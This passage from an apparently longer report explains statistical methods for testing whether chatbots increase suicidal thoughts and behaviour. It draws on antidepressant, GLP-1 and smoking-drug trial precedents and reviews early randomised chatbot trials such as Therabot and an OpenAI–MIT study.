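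If a chatbot affects suicidal thoughts and acts differently, a combined outcome mostly measures the effect on thoughts, because they are more common. It can also have less power than counting acts alone. Suppose a chatbot doubles suicidal behaviour from 0.2% to 0.4% of users, while another 0.6% have ideation alone in both groups. Researchers need about 11,700 people per group if they count only behaviour, but about 35,000 if they count both, because they are then comparing 0.8% with 1%. If the chatbot doubled ideation as well, the combined outcome would require only about 2,900 per group. Adding milder events therefore helps when the chatbot affects them about as much as serious ones, but researchers rarely know beforehand whether it does.

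Critics also object that suicidal thoughts are poor predictors of death. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies of about 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. People who had expressed suicidal ideation had 3.4 times the odds of later suicide, although results varied widely between studies. Only 41% of those who died had expressed ideation at the earlier assessment. Outside psychiatric settings, the figure was 22%, and about 0.3% of people who expressed ideation later died by suicide.

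These figures don't settle the dispute. The 0.3% is low largely because suicide is rare, and suicidal thoughts might still be a reasonable guide to whether a product is dangerous even if they poorly predict which individual will die. That depends on whether products that increase suicidal thoughts also increase deaths. Finding out would require reliable estimates of both effects for many products or treatments, and deaths are too rare to provide them. Suicidal thoughts are also a form of suffering, so a chatbot that caused more of them would do harm even if nobody died.

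One compromise is to count only the more serious thoughts. In McHugh and colleagues' analysis, the odds ratio for later suicide was 8.5 for people with suicide plans and 3.0 for those with a wish to die, but these figures come from only four and two studies, respectively. Another compromise is to count attempts, which Pompili and colleagues estimate are 20 to 30 times as common as deaths. If attempts are 25 times as common, detecting a 50% rise would take about 22,300 people per group for a year, instead of the 560,000 needed when counting deaths. A small trial may have to combine thoughts with acts. A developer with millions of users could make suicidal behaviour the main outcome and report ideation separately.

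### Looking at the results early

Researchers should check for evidence of harm during a year-long trial, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a chatbot has no effect and researchers test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced times, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

Technology companies face this problem constantly in A/B tests, where they randomly assign users to different versions of a product and watch the results on a dashboard. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) report in *Always Valid Inference* that continuous checking can more than double the false alarm rate by the time a test has 10,000 observations. Someone who keeps collecting data until the result is significant is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if the two versions are identical.

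Clinical trials commonly use group sequential methods, as *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) notes. Researchers plan a few looks at the data and apply a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would use. In the simplest version, testing at the 1% level at each of five looks keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

Newer "anytime-valid" tests let researchers stop a study whenever they like, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) stresses that this includes times they had not planned. In Johari and colleagues' test, a computer keeps a running ratio of how well the data fit a range of possible effects to how well they fit no effect. If there is no effect, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so researchers who stop only when it does have at most that chance of a false alarm, however often they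 look.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation of an experiment with no real effect, in which the test ran after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms, while the anytime-valid version kept the false-alarm rate below 5%. At any given sample size, the anytime-valid test is less likely to detect a real effect than a single planned analysis, but it lets researchers stop much sooner if the effect turns out to be large.

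Reviewers who update a pooled analysis whenever new trials appear also take repeated looks at the data. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors versus placebo in patients with major depressive disorder* adjusted for this. The ordinary confidence interval for the relative risk of suicide was 0.16 to 2.81, and the adjusted one was 0.01 to 226.85. The adjusted interval is so wide because the trials had far too little data on suicide. They also had far too little data on suicide attempts and ideation.

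### Testing many versions

A developer that releases models every few weeks will also run many separate tests. If it tests 20 harmless versions at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look harmful. Dividing the threshold by 20 solves this, but each test then needs about 1.9 times as many people.

Johari and colleagues show how to control the false discovery rate instead. This is the expected share of alarms that are false. Suppose two of the 20 versions really are harmful and each test has 80% power. At the 5% level, the developer can expect 1.6 true alarms and 0.9 false ones, so about a third of its alarms will be false. This may be acceptable for a safety study if the developer follows every alarm with a second trial in new users. The second trial will also give a fairer estimate of the effect, since a version that stands out among 20 probably does so partly by luck.

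### Calling a product "no worse"

Before releasing an update, a developer may want to show that it is no more harmful than the version it replaces. To test this, researchers choose a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest increase in risk they would accept. They call the new version "no worse" only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a study that is too small will rarely find one even if it exists.

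The required sample depends heavily on the margin. If the true risk is 0.15% with both versions, a margin of 0.03 percentage points requires about 261,000 people per group. A margin of 0.15 points requires only 10,400, but it would let the risk almost double. Developers therefore have an incentive to choose a generous margin. On a product with 1.2 billion weekly users, even an increase of 0.03 points would mean another 360,000 people a week writing about suicidal planning or intent. Statistics can't determine how large an increase is acceptable, so a regulator or an independent panel should decide before the trial begins. A company that has already seen the interval can choose a margin wide enough to pass.

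Small permitted increases in risk can also add up. If each update may carry up to 10% more risk than the one before, the tenth could carry 2.6 times the original risk. To prevent this, a developer could compare every update with the same early version, or set a limit on the total increase.

Careless research makes harm harder to detect, so it makes it easier to claim that a chatbot is no worse than the comparison. Participants who ignore their assignment make the two groups more alike. Misclassified chats can also make the groups look more alike if the margin is a relative risk. In the earlier example, a classifier with 99% specificity made a true doubling look like a 12% increase, which would fall within a 20% margin.

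### What large numbers cannot fix

Large developers have far more participants available than the drug companies had. Detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% would take a trial of 574,000 people, about one in 2,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. All the FDA's adult trials together had fewer than 100,000 participants.

With 100 million people per group, a developer could detect a relative increase of 1%, from 0.15% to 0.1515%. Gan warns that very large studies can find statistically significant effects that are too small to matter clinically, and this increase would be negligible for any one user. But across 1.2 billion weekly users, it would mean another 18,000 people a week, so a developer cannot dismiss an effect merely because it is small.

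A larger sample reduces only random error. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that two versions are equally safe but the classifier's specificity is 99.0% for one and 99.1% for the other. With a million users per group, the estimated relative risk is 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.13. With 100 million per group, the estimate is still 1.10, but the interval narrows to between 1.09 and 1.10. Both intervals exclude the true value of 1, and the larger study gives stronger evidence against it.

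Developers can collect logs from 100 million people at little extra cost, but logs are their weakest measurement. Studies that use surveys or health records will be much smaller, though they can still be large enough to be useful. If 2% of people report suicidal ideation in a survey outside the chatbot, a trial with 10,000 people per group could detect a rise to 2.6%.

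## Pooling trials and looking for the groups at risk

The adult antidepressant trials averaged 267 participants each, far too few to detect a change in suicidality, and many recorded only one suicidal event or none. The FDA therefore had to combine them in a meta-analysis, which estimates an effect from several studies at once. With enough participants, researchers can also use a meta-analysis to look for groups that a treatment harms even though it helps others.

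### Comparing people only within their own trial

The simplest way to combine trials is to add up everyone who took the drug and everyone who took placebo, but this can make the drug appear to have an effect when it has none. In this invented example, the drug makes no difference in either trial.

| Trial | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe depression | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 1 |
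| Mild anxiety | 5 of 500 (1%) | 5 of 500 (1%) | 1 |
| Simple total | 45 of 1,500 (3%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 1.2 |

In the total, the drug appears to raise the risk by a fifth. This happens because the depression trial, where the risk was higher, put twice as many people on the drug as on placebo, as a company might do to test two doses against one placebo group. Two-thirds of the people on the drug therefore came from that trial, compared with half of those on placebo. Random assignment made the drug and placebo groups alike within each trial but not in the total, because people weren't assigned to trials at random.

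In the adult trials of paroxetine for psychiatric conditions, for example, 50 of 9,919 people on the drug had suicidal ideation or behaviour, compared with 29 of 6,972 on placebo. Those totals give an odds ratio of 1.21. When Stone and colleagues compared people only with others in the same trial, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.42). Neither odds ratio is clearly different from 1, but the first is above 1 and the second is below it.

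A stratified analysis avoids the problem by making the comparison inside each trial first and then combining the results. One common formula, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, is:

odds ratio = sum of (a × d ÷ n) ÷ sum of (b × c ÷ n)

For each trial, a and b are the numbers of people on the drug with and without an event, c and d are the corresponding numbers for placebo, and n is the total number of people in the trial. In the invented example, the depression trial adds 12.8 to both sums and the anxiety trial adds 2.475 to both, so the odds ratio is exactly 1.

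Stone and colleagues mainly used a related method, conditional logistic regression, and got similar results with the Mantel-Haenszel formula. Given the number of events in each trial, the regression calculates how likely they were to divide between drug and placebo as they did. Suppose a trial puts two-thirds of its patients on the drug and three patients have an event. If the drug is harmless, all three will be on the drug about 30% of the time. One such trial is weak evidence of harm, but a similar excess across dozens of trials would be strong evidence. A trial with no events doesn't affect the odds ratio, however many people it enrolled, but it does affect the estimated difference in absolute risk because it shows that events are rare.

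### The trials in children and adolescents

Hammad and colleagues pooled 24 antidepressant trials with 4,582 young patients. Drug companies ran 23 of them, and the other was the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study (TADS), the federally funded fluoxetine trial. The relative risk of suicidality on the drugs was 1.95 (1.28 to 2.98), based on 20 trials because the other four had no suicidal events, and nobody in the 24 trials died by suicide.

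*Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* (Antonuccio and Healy, 2012) repeats the usual summary of this result, that about 4% of patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. Those percentages look too high for the main outcome, because only 89 patients, 1.9% of the total, met its definition. If the groups were about the same size, a relative risk of 1.95 implies about 2.6% on the drugs and 1.3% on placebo. The 4% and 2% may describe the depression trials alone or a broader outcome. Both pairs of percentages give a relative risk of about 2, but the first implies about 20 extra patients per 1,000 treated and the second about 13.

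The estimated relative risk varied widely between drugs: 1.52 (0.75 to 3.09) for fluoxetine, 2.65 (1.00 to 7.02) for paroxetine and 4.97 (1.09 to 22.72) for venlafaxine. The intervals overlap too much to rank the drugs. TADS was the only single trial with a statistically significant increase, so without pooling, the FDA would have had only inconclusive results from the other trials.

One weakness of the pooled analysis is that it included the paroxetine trials that had prompted the concern in 2003. The FDA's *Meta-Analyses of Randomized Controlled Clinical Trials* (2018), draft guidance on pooling trials to study drug safety, explains that including the trial that prompted a suspicion makes the confidence interval hard to interpret, and recommends repeating the analysis without it. Leaving out paroxetine would probably have lowered the ratio somewhat. But the estimates for fluoxetine, sertraline,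 citalopram and venlafaxine were also above 1, so the result did not depend on paroxetine alone.

Bridge and colleagues' *Clinical response and risk for reported suicidal ideation and suicide attempts* (2007) pooled 27 trials in people under 19 and found a smaller increase. Suicidal ideation or attempts were 0.7 percentage points more common on the drugs (0.1 to 1.3), or one extra patient for every 143 treated. Again, nobody died by suicide.

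An account on PsychiatryOnline links the smaller difference to the statistical model. Bridge and colleagues used random-effects methods, which assume that the true effect varies between trials and estimate its average. They also pooled differences in risk instead of ratios. A trial with very few events shows a tiny difference that looks precise, so it can pull the average difference towards zero. The two analyses also used slightly different sets of trials. The gap between their results is smaller than the familiar 4% and 2% suggest, because the counts in Hammad and colleagues' analysis imply a difference of about 1.3 percentage points.

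The increase was statistically significant across all conditions together but not within any one of them. It was 0.9 points for depression, 0.5 for obsessive-compulsive disorder and 0.7 for other anxiety disorders. All three estimates are close to the overall figure, but their intervals are wider because each covers fewer patients. The lack of significance within each condition therefore doesn't show that the risk is absent.

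The benefits varied much more. For every 100 patients treated, 11 more responded to the drug than to placebo in the depression trials, and 37 more in the trials for anxiety disorders other than obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the depression trials, that is about 12 extra responses for each extra patient with suicidal thoughts or an attempt. Antonuccio and Healy argue that deciding how many children must benefit to justify harming one is a value judgement that no method of pooling trials can settle.

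Other meta-analyses in young people gave similar ratios. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* (Hawkins, Coryell and colleagues, 2021) lists three, with estimates of 1.58, 1.67 and 1.70. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because few trials existed and the analyses shared many of them.

### What one larger trial added

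TADS is a useful check on the pooled result because it did not depend on a drug company. According to the National Institute of Mental Health (2004), which paid for it, the trial enrolled 439 adolescents with major depression at 13 sites. Researchers randomly assigned them to fluoxetine, placebo, cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour), or fluoxetine plus the therapy.

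In the first 12 weeks of TADS, ten patients on fluoxetine alone and three on placebo had suicidal events, and Spielmans and colleagues count five on therapy alone and five on the combination of the two treatments. The trial also shows how a treatment can help most patients while harming a few. *The Treatment for Adolescents With Depression Study (TADS)* (2007) reports that over the full 36 weeks, suicidal ideation fell on average in all three active treatment groups, though least on fluoxetine alone. Yet 14.7% of patients on fluoxetine alone had suicidal events, compared with 8.4% on the combination and 6.3% on therapy alone.

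The report concludes that adding therapy makes the medication safer. This may be true, but the difference could also be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 16 of 109 patients on fluoxetine alone and 9 of 107 on the combination, a difference of about 6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 points in favor of fluoxetine alone to 15 points in favor of the combination. Patients also knew whether they were receiving therapy. If the extra sessions gave them more chances to mention suicidal thoughts, the combination's true advantage could be larger than the measured one.

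### Age in the adult trials

In the 372 adult trials, 134 people attempted suicide and 10 prepared for it without making an attempt, in addition to the eight who died. Across all 99,231 participants, the odds ratios for suicidality (0.85) and deaths (2.13) were not clearly different from 1.

Among people with psychiatric conditions, the result depended strongly on age:

| Age | Odds ratio for suicidality | Difference per 1,000 people on the drug | Odds ratio for suicidal behaviour |
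|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) | 5.3 more | 2.30 (1.04 to 5.09) |
| 25 to 64 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | 1.5 fewer | 1.03 (0.68 to 1.58) |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) | 6.3 fewer | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.58) |

(The abstract of the paper gives 0.87 for suicidal behaviour at ages 25 to 64, but according to the detailed results that figure covers everyone aged 25 and over.)

The average for all ages therefore depends on the ages of the people in the trials. Under-25s made up only 9.6% of the psychiatric patients, and overall there were 1.3 fewer people with suicidality per 1,000 on the drugs. If under-25s had made up 27%, the harm to them would have cancelled out the benefit to everyone else. At 50%, there would have been about 1.7 more people with suicidality per 1,000. A chatbot could likewise look protective in one company's study and harmful in another's just because the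 second company has younger users.

To show that a drug affects two groups differently, researchers need to compare the two effects directly. A result can be statistically significant in one group and not in the other because the smaller group has too few people. Stone and colleagues made the direct comparison and found that the odds ratio for suicidality in under-25s was 2.05 times the odds ratio in people aged 25 and over (confidence interval 1.26 to 3.34). The evidence that young adults respond differently is stronger than the evidence that the drugs harm them, because the confidence interval for the under-25s' own odds ratio includes 1.

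The team also treated age as a continuous variable, so it did not have to choose cut-offs between age groups. The odds ratio for suicidality fell by 2.6% with each year of age (1.3% to 3.9%). At that rate, the odds ratio for a 60-year-old would be about a third of that for a 20-year-old. The odds ratio for suicidal behaviour fell by 4.6% a year.

Smaller age bands show how easily chance can make a group look at risk. In people aged 45 to 54, the odds ratio for suicidal behaviour was 2.29, almost the same as in under-25s. But this estimate came from only 20 people, its confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 7.14, and the age bands on either side showed no increase. Someone searching the results for a vulnerable group could have reported a danger to middle-aged people.

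### A test the plan did not allow

The FDA had tried to prevent such a search by fixing the order of its tests in advance. It would look for an increase in suicidality first among all adults, then among the under-25s, then among people aged 25 to 34, and to limit false alarms it would stop as soon as a test did not find one. The first test did not find an increase, so under its own rules the FDA should not have treated the result in young adults as confirmed. It also added the analysis of age as a continuous variable after seeing the data.

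The finding is still worth taking seriously. The FDA had named young adults in advance because the children's trials had already shown an increase, and none of those trials was in the adult analysis. The trend with age was also so strong that chance alone would produce one at least as strong only about once in 10,000 analyses (p = 0.0001).

However, the trend alone does not show that the drugs harm young adults. A steep decline with age could occur if the drugs had no effect at 20 and prevented suicidality at 70. The trend depends partly on the protective effect in older people, which is based on 12 people with suicidality on the drugs and 24 on placebo. The evidence of harm to the young comes from the results for young adults and children. Roughly combining those two estimates, weighted by their precision, gives a ratio of about 1.8, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.5. The drugs therefore probably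 harm some young adults, although the size of the harm is uncertain.

The order of the tests was also a poor choice. If a drug harms the young and helps the old, the effects can cancel out, and under the plan the young then can't be tested separately, just when it matters most. It would be better to test the vulnerable group from the start and use a stricter threshold for each test, such as 2.5% for young adults and 2.5% for everyone. Even then, the adult trials would not have been enough on their own, because the p-values for under-25s were 0.07 for suicidality and 0.04 for suicidal behaviour, so the FDA needed the children's trials to make its case.

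### When pooling removed a warning

Pooling can also lead a regulator to withdraw a warning. GLP-1 drugs, such as Wegovy, lower blood sugar and reduce appetite. The versions approved for weight loss carried a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour because of reports involving older weight-loss medicines, but the versions approved for diabetes did not.

In July 2023, the FDA began to investigate reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs. Individual trials had too few cases to be informative, so it pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients. In January 2026, it announced that it had found no increased risk and asked the manufacturers of Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound to remove the warning (FDA, 2026). It had also compared health insurance records for about 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another type of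 diabetes drug, and found no increase in self-harm.

The announcement gives no relative risk or confidence interval, so readers can't tell how large an increase the trials ruled out. *Impact of GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists on Suicide Behavior* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 trials and found a relative risk of 0.84 (0.54 to 1.32). That smaller analysis doesn't rule out an increase of up to about a third.

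Here too, the results depended on how cases were counted. *Neuropsychiatric Outcomes Associated with GLP-1 Receptor Agonists in Adults* describes trials of liraglutide, the drug in Saxenda, in which 0.3% of patients on the drug and 0.1% on placebo had suicidal thoughts or behaviour recorded as an adverse event. When staff used the C-SSRS to ask everyone directly, 1.0% of each group reported suicidal ideation.

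Removing the warning seems reasonable, since it was based on other medicines and neither the trials nor the insurance records supported it. The evidence is weaker for people already at high risk of suicide. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* reports that many trials excluded them, and the FDA's announcement gives no separate results by age or psychiatric history.

### Shared outcomes and individual data

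To pool chatbot studies, developers would first need to define and collect outcomes in the same way. If one study counts a passive wish to be dead and another counts only plans and attempts, each can still compare its own groups fairly, but the combined ratio would mix two different outcomes. Each study should report every C-CASA category separately, along with the dates of events, so that reviewers can apply one definition to all the studies.

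A stratified odds ratio requires only four numbers from each trial: the counts of people with and without an event in each group. Developers could share these without sharing any conversations. They could also provide the four numbers for each subgroup, although very small counts might identify someone.

With individual data, reviewers could also treat age as a continuous variable and check whether events happened in the first weeks and whether people in one group dropped out sooner. They would not need any chats. An independent organisation could hold a record for each participant with the assigned version, age, suicidal ideation at the start, previous chatbot use, and the date and code of each event. It would need access to a sample of the original surveys or health records to check the codes.

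Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in adolescents, shows why that check matters. Spielmans and colleagues recount that the original article reported five suicidal events on paroxetine, while researchers who later gained access to the company's records counted ten.

### Results that companies would rather not publish

Pooling only published studies could make chatbots look safer than they are. Spielmans and colleagues cite a comparison of journal articles with the companies' online records for 142 trials of psychiatric drugs. The articles left out 53% of the suicides and 46% of the other suicidal events and injuries in those records.

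Some whole trials also went unpublished. Antonuccio and Healy summarise a review of 74 antidepressant trials that companies had submitted to the FDA. Of the 38 with positive results for the drug's effectiveness, 37 were published. Of the 36 that the FDA judged negative, 22 were not published and another 11 were published as if they had been positive.

Chatbot companies have even more opportunity to be selective, because they can run many comparisons between versions without telling anyone. To prevent this, they could register every comparison that measures suicidal thoughts or behaviour before it starts, and deposit the results whatever they are. The FDA advises reviewers to publish their plan before choosing trials, and to have the trials chosen by people who don't know the results. It also prefers a few good trials to a larger set that includes poor ones. Size alone should therefore not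 give a huge comparison based on chat logs more weight than a smaller one that surveys every participant.

### Choosing the groups beforehand

Minors and young adults are obvious groups to name in advance, given the antidepressant results. People with earlier suicidal ideation and heavy users are also good candidates. Testing four groups raises the chance of a false alarm, so each test should use a stricter significance threshold, such as 1.25%.

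Even with this adjustment, testing for an effect in the right group can require far fewer people than testing for an average effect. Suppose 10% of users are minors, and 2% of both minors and adults would have suicidal ideation without the chatbot. If the chatbot doubles the risk for minors to 4% and doesn't affect adults, the average risk rises only to 2.2%, and researchers would need about 80,600 people per group to detect that. To detect the doubling among minors, they would need about 11,400 people of all ages per group at the usual threshold, or 16,200 at the stricter one. If they recruited only minors, they would need a tenth as many.

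In TADS, as Spielmans and colleagues note, patients' own ratings of their suicidal ideation at the start predicted who would later have a suicidal event. These ratings help identify patients at risk, but they don't show which patients the treatment harms.

Which group a chatbot appears to harm more can also depend on whether researchers compare relative or absolute increases in risk. Suppose a chatbot raises the risk from 10% to 12% in people with earlier ideation and from 0.5% to 1% in everyone else. The relative increase is larger in the second group, but the first has 20 extra cases per 1,000 people and the second has 5. Researchers should report both increases, because a developer deciding whom to protect first will usually care more about the number of extra cases.

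Researchers should identify heavy users by how much they used the chatbot before the study began. People who are getting worse may talk to the chatbot for longer, so grouping participants by their use during the study would undo the balance that random assignment created. Researchers can ask people who are new to the product how much they have used other chatbots.

### Which models belong together

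Before seeing the results, researchers also need to decide which models to combine. Stone and colleagues pooled 18 antidepressants and tested whether their effects differed. They found little sign that they did, except for some differences among the SSRIs, a group that includes fluoxetine and sertraline. The odds ratio was 0.51 (0.29 to 0.91) for sertraline and 2.44 (0.90 to 6.63) for escitalopram. With 18 drugs to test, one could easily stand out by chance.

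Chatbots are harder to group than drugs because two versions of ChatGPT may respond quite differently to someone in distress, while companion chatbots from two companies may behave almost alike. The main analysis could cover a single product and combine only versions with the same basic features, such as memory between conversations and how they handle a crisis. A second analysis could pool products from several companies and test whether the effect varies with those features. If the results vary widely, researchers should report each product separately instead of relying on the average.

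Pooled trials must also make the same comparison. A trial of a chatbot against no chatbot measures a different effect from a trial of a new version against an old one. If both versions double the risk, the trial comparing them will give a relative risk of 1, and averaging it with the first trial would understate the harm.

Researchers can sometimes link such trials. If the old version raises the risk by 50% compared with no chatbot, and the new version raises it by 20% compared with the old one, the new version's relative risk compared with no chatbot is 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8. Network meta-analysis uses this idea, but the FDA recommends it only when the trials have similar designs, participants and definitions. The result includes the uncertainty from both trials.

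The FDA suggests checking whether results change with the date of the trial, because older trials may no longer reflect current medical practice. Chatbot models also go out of date, so researchers should repeat the analysis using only versions that are still available.

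## Randomised comparisons of chatbots

Researchers have few chatbot trials to pool so far, and most of these tested whether a chatbot makes people feel better. Finding out whether a chatbot makes anyone suicidal would take far more participants, a carefully chosen comparison group and a plan for helping people in danger.

### What each comparison can answer

A chatbot can only raise or lower the risk relative to some alternative, and researchers have several to choose from.

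| Comparison | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or no chatbot | Does using it change the risk at all? | People asked to avoid chatbots can easily open one |
| New model or old model | Does the update change the risk? | Both models could be harmful |
| One way of replying to suicidal statements or another | Which reply policy is safer? | Most users never write anything that the policy covers |
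| Chatbot or human care | Can it replace a therapist? | The answer may not apply to people who have no therapist |
| Chatbot or waiting list | Is it better than waiting for treatment? | People who expect treatment soon may not look for other help |

Families and regulators are mostly interested in the first comparison, but developers can run the second far more easily. A trial with three groups can make both comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone.

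A trial of reply policies can be much smaller if researchers randomise people only when they first write something suicidal, because everyone else would get the same replies under either policy. Nobody can give proper consent in the middle of a crisis, so researchers would have to ask for it beforehand.

### Blinding and control groups

People know whether they have been talking to a chatbot, so those who get one may expect to feel better and say that they do, and those who don't may be disappointed. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a paper for the agency's advisers, notes that many people in mental health trials improve on placebo. It describes the usual remedy as a control app that matches the real one in everything, including how long people spend on it, except the therapeutic element. This is hard to arrange for a chatbot,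 because a control chatbot that discusses only films might still relieve loneliness, and an app that doesn't converse is easy to recognise as the control.

Blinding participants is easier when a trial compares two chatbots. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a double-blind trial of Woebot, a self-help chatbot. For two weeks, 81 adults used a version with generative AI and 79 used one that followed fixed rules. Some participants may have guessed which version they had, since scripted replies can sound stilted. Researchers can check whether participants could tell by asking them to guess at the end. Two successive models from one developer would usually be harder to tell apart.

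In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed what evidence the agency should require for mental health devices that use generative AI. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members felt that waiting lists "may not be ideal" as controls. They wanted participants who resembled real patients, and analyses that accounted for adverse events and false negatives. According to the minutes, published as the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they also wanted as few exclusions as possible and a false-negative rate for safety events (how often the device misses someone in danger). For devices sold without a prescription, they wanted independent investigators to run trials "over a substantial duration of time", but neither document gives a minimum. For children, they asked for large trials involving paediatric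 specialists.

Measuring a chatbot's false-negative rate requires another source of cases, such as a survey or a clinical interview, because the chatbot's own alerts don't include the cases it missed. The objection to waiting-list controls is also sound, although a waiting list may be close to the real alternative for someone who would otherwise get no care.

The committee's main scenario was a prescription chatbot for adults with diagnosed depression. The chair said the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, so the committee's advice doesn't formally cover ChatGPT. But a trial of a general-purpose chatbot would face the same problems.

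### The trials so far

Researchers at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes the trial, which enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 received daily prompts to use Therabot and 104 were on a waiting list. Scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale, fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. One of the nine questions is about thoughts of death or self-harm, but the reported result is the total score.

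*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal ideation, and another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. These counts can't show whether Therabot raised or lowered the risk, because people on the waiting list had no chats for staff to read. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, told the FDA's advisers that his team monitored every message in near real time and assessed people's risk when necessary. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) also describes crisis prompts built into the app. The trial therefore compared a closely supervised chatbot with no chatbot and no such supervision. If the Therabot group had had fewer suicide attempts, the supervision might have been the reason.

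OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a larger trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. The four main outcomes, which did not include suicidality, were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

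Everyone in this trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, but they chose how long to talk, and lonelier people may talk more. The comparison of voice with text is also less secure, because the main analysis adjusted for time spent chatting. The assignment itself affected that time, so adjusting for it can make the groups less comparable. Daily use was 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 minutes with the expressive voice.

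Dropout was a bigger problem. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis. The researchers excluded people for reasons that included missing the daily task three days in a row, so someone who became suicidal and stopped taking part would have been left out of the analysis.

Still, the trial shows that a developer can do much of what a safety trial requires. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, gave participants accounts preset to their assigned version, and ran the surveys outside ChatGPT. Participants agreed to have their conversations analysed, and OpenAI removed identifying details before MIT received them.

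The student trial kept its participants better. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to a wellbeing app called Flourish or to a waiting list for six weeks. Just over 70% of each group completed the last survey, and the analysis kept everyone in their original group. Students with the app reported somewhat more positive feelings and less loneliness than the others, but depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly. The main article gives no result for suicidality. (Two of its authors work for the company behind the app, and a third owns shares in it.)

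Rearranging the sample-size formula given earlier gives how common an outcome must be for a trial of a given size to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

| Trial | People in each group compared | What it recorded about suicidality | Comparison-group risk needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | About 105 | Staff interventions, in the chatbot group only | 16% |
| OpenAI and MIT | About 327 | Not a main outcome | 6% |
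| Students | About 243 | No result in the main article | 8% |
| Kuta and colleagues | About 62 | Not a stated outcome | 23% |

The OpenAI and MIT trial had the most statistical power, but it would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference if 2% of people in one group and 4% in another had suicidal ideation. Cachia and colleagues cite a survey in which 11% of American students had considered suicide in the past year. The share over six weeks would be lower, probably below the 8% their trial needed.

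The Therabot trial may be an exception for mild ideation. Among people with depression, 16% might well report at least passing thoughts of death, and the trial might have detected a doubling of that rate. It was far too small to detect a doubling of anything rarer, such as suicide attempts. The researchers could publish each group's answers to the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death.

### How a large trial led to the removal of a boxed warning

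EAGLES, the Evaluating Adverse Events in a Global Smoking Cessation Study, is the best precedent for a trial designed to resolve a psychiatric boxed warning. Varenicline (sold as Chantix) and bupropion (Zyban) help people stop smoking. In 2009 the FDA required boxed warnings after reports of serious changes in mood and behaviour in people taking them. It also ordered the manufacturers, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, to run a large trial, whose results the FDA (2016) summarised.

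The trial enrolled 8,144 smokers in 16 countries, half of them with a psychiatric diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 people to each of four treatments, which were varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch and placebo. Treatment was double-blind and lasted 12 weeks, with another 12 weeks of follow-up.

The main outcome covered 16 kinds of psychiatric event, from anxiety and agitation to suicidal ideation, suicidal behaviour and suicide (Beard, Jackson and colleagues, 2021, *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events*). Most counted if they were moderate or severe, but anxiety, depression, hostility and feeling abnormal counted only if severe, because nicotine withdrawal often causes milder forms. Interviewers asked everyone about these symptoms at each clinic visit.

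The FDA's figures for the share of people with such an event were:

| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

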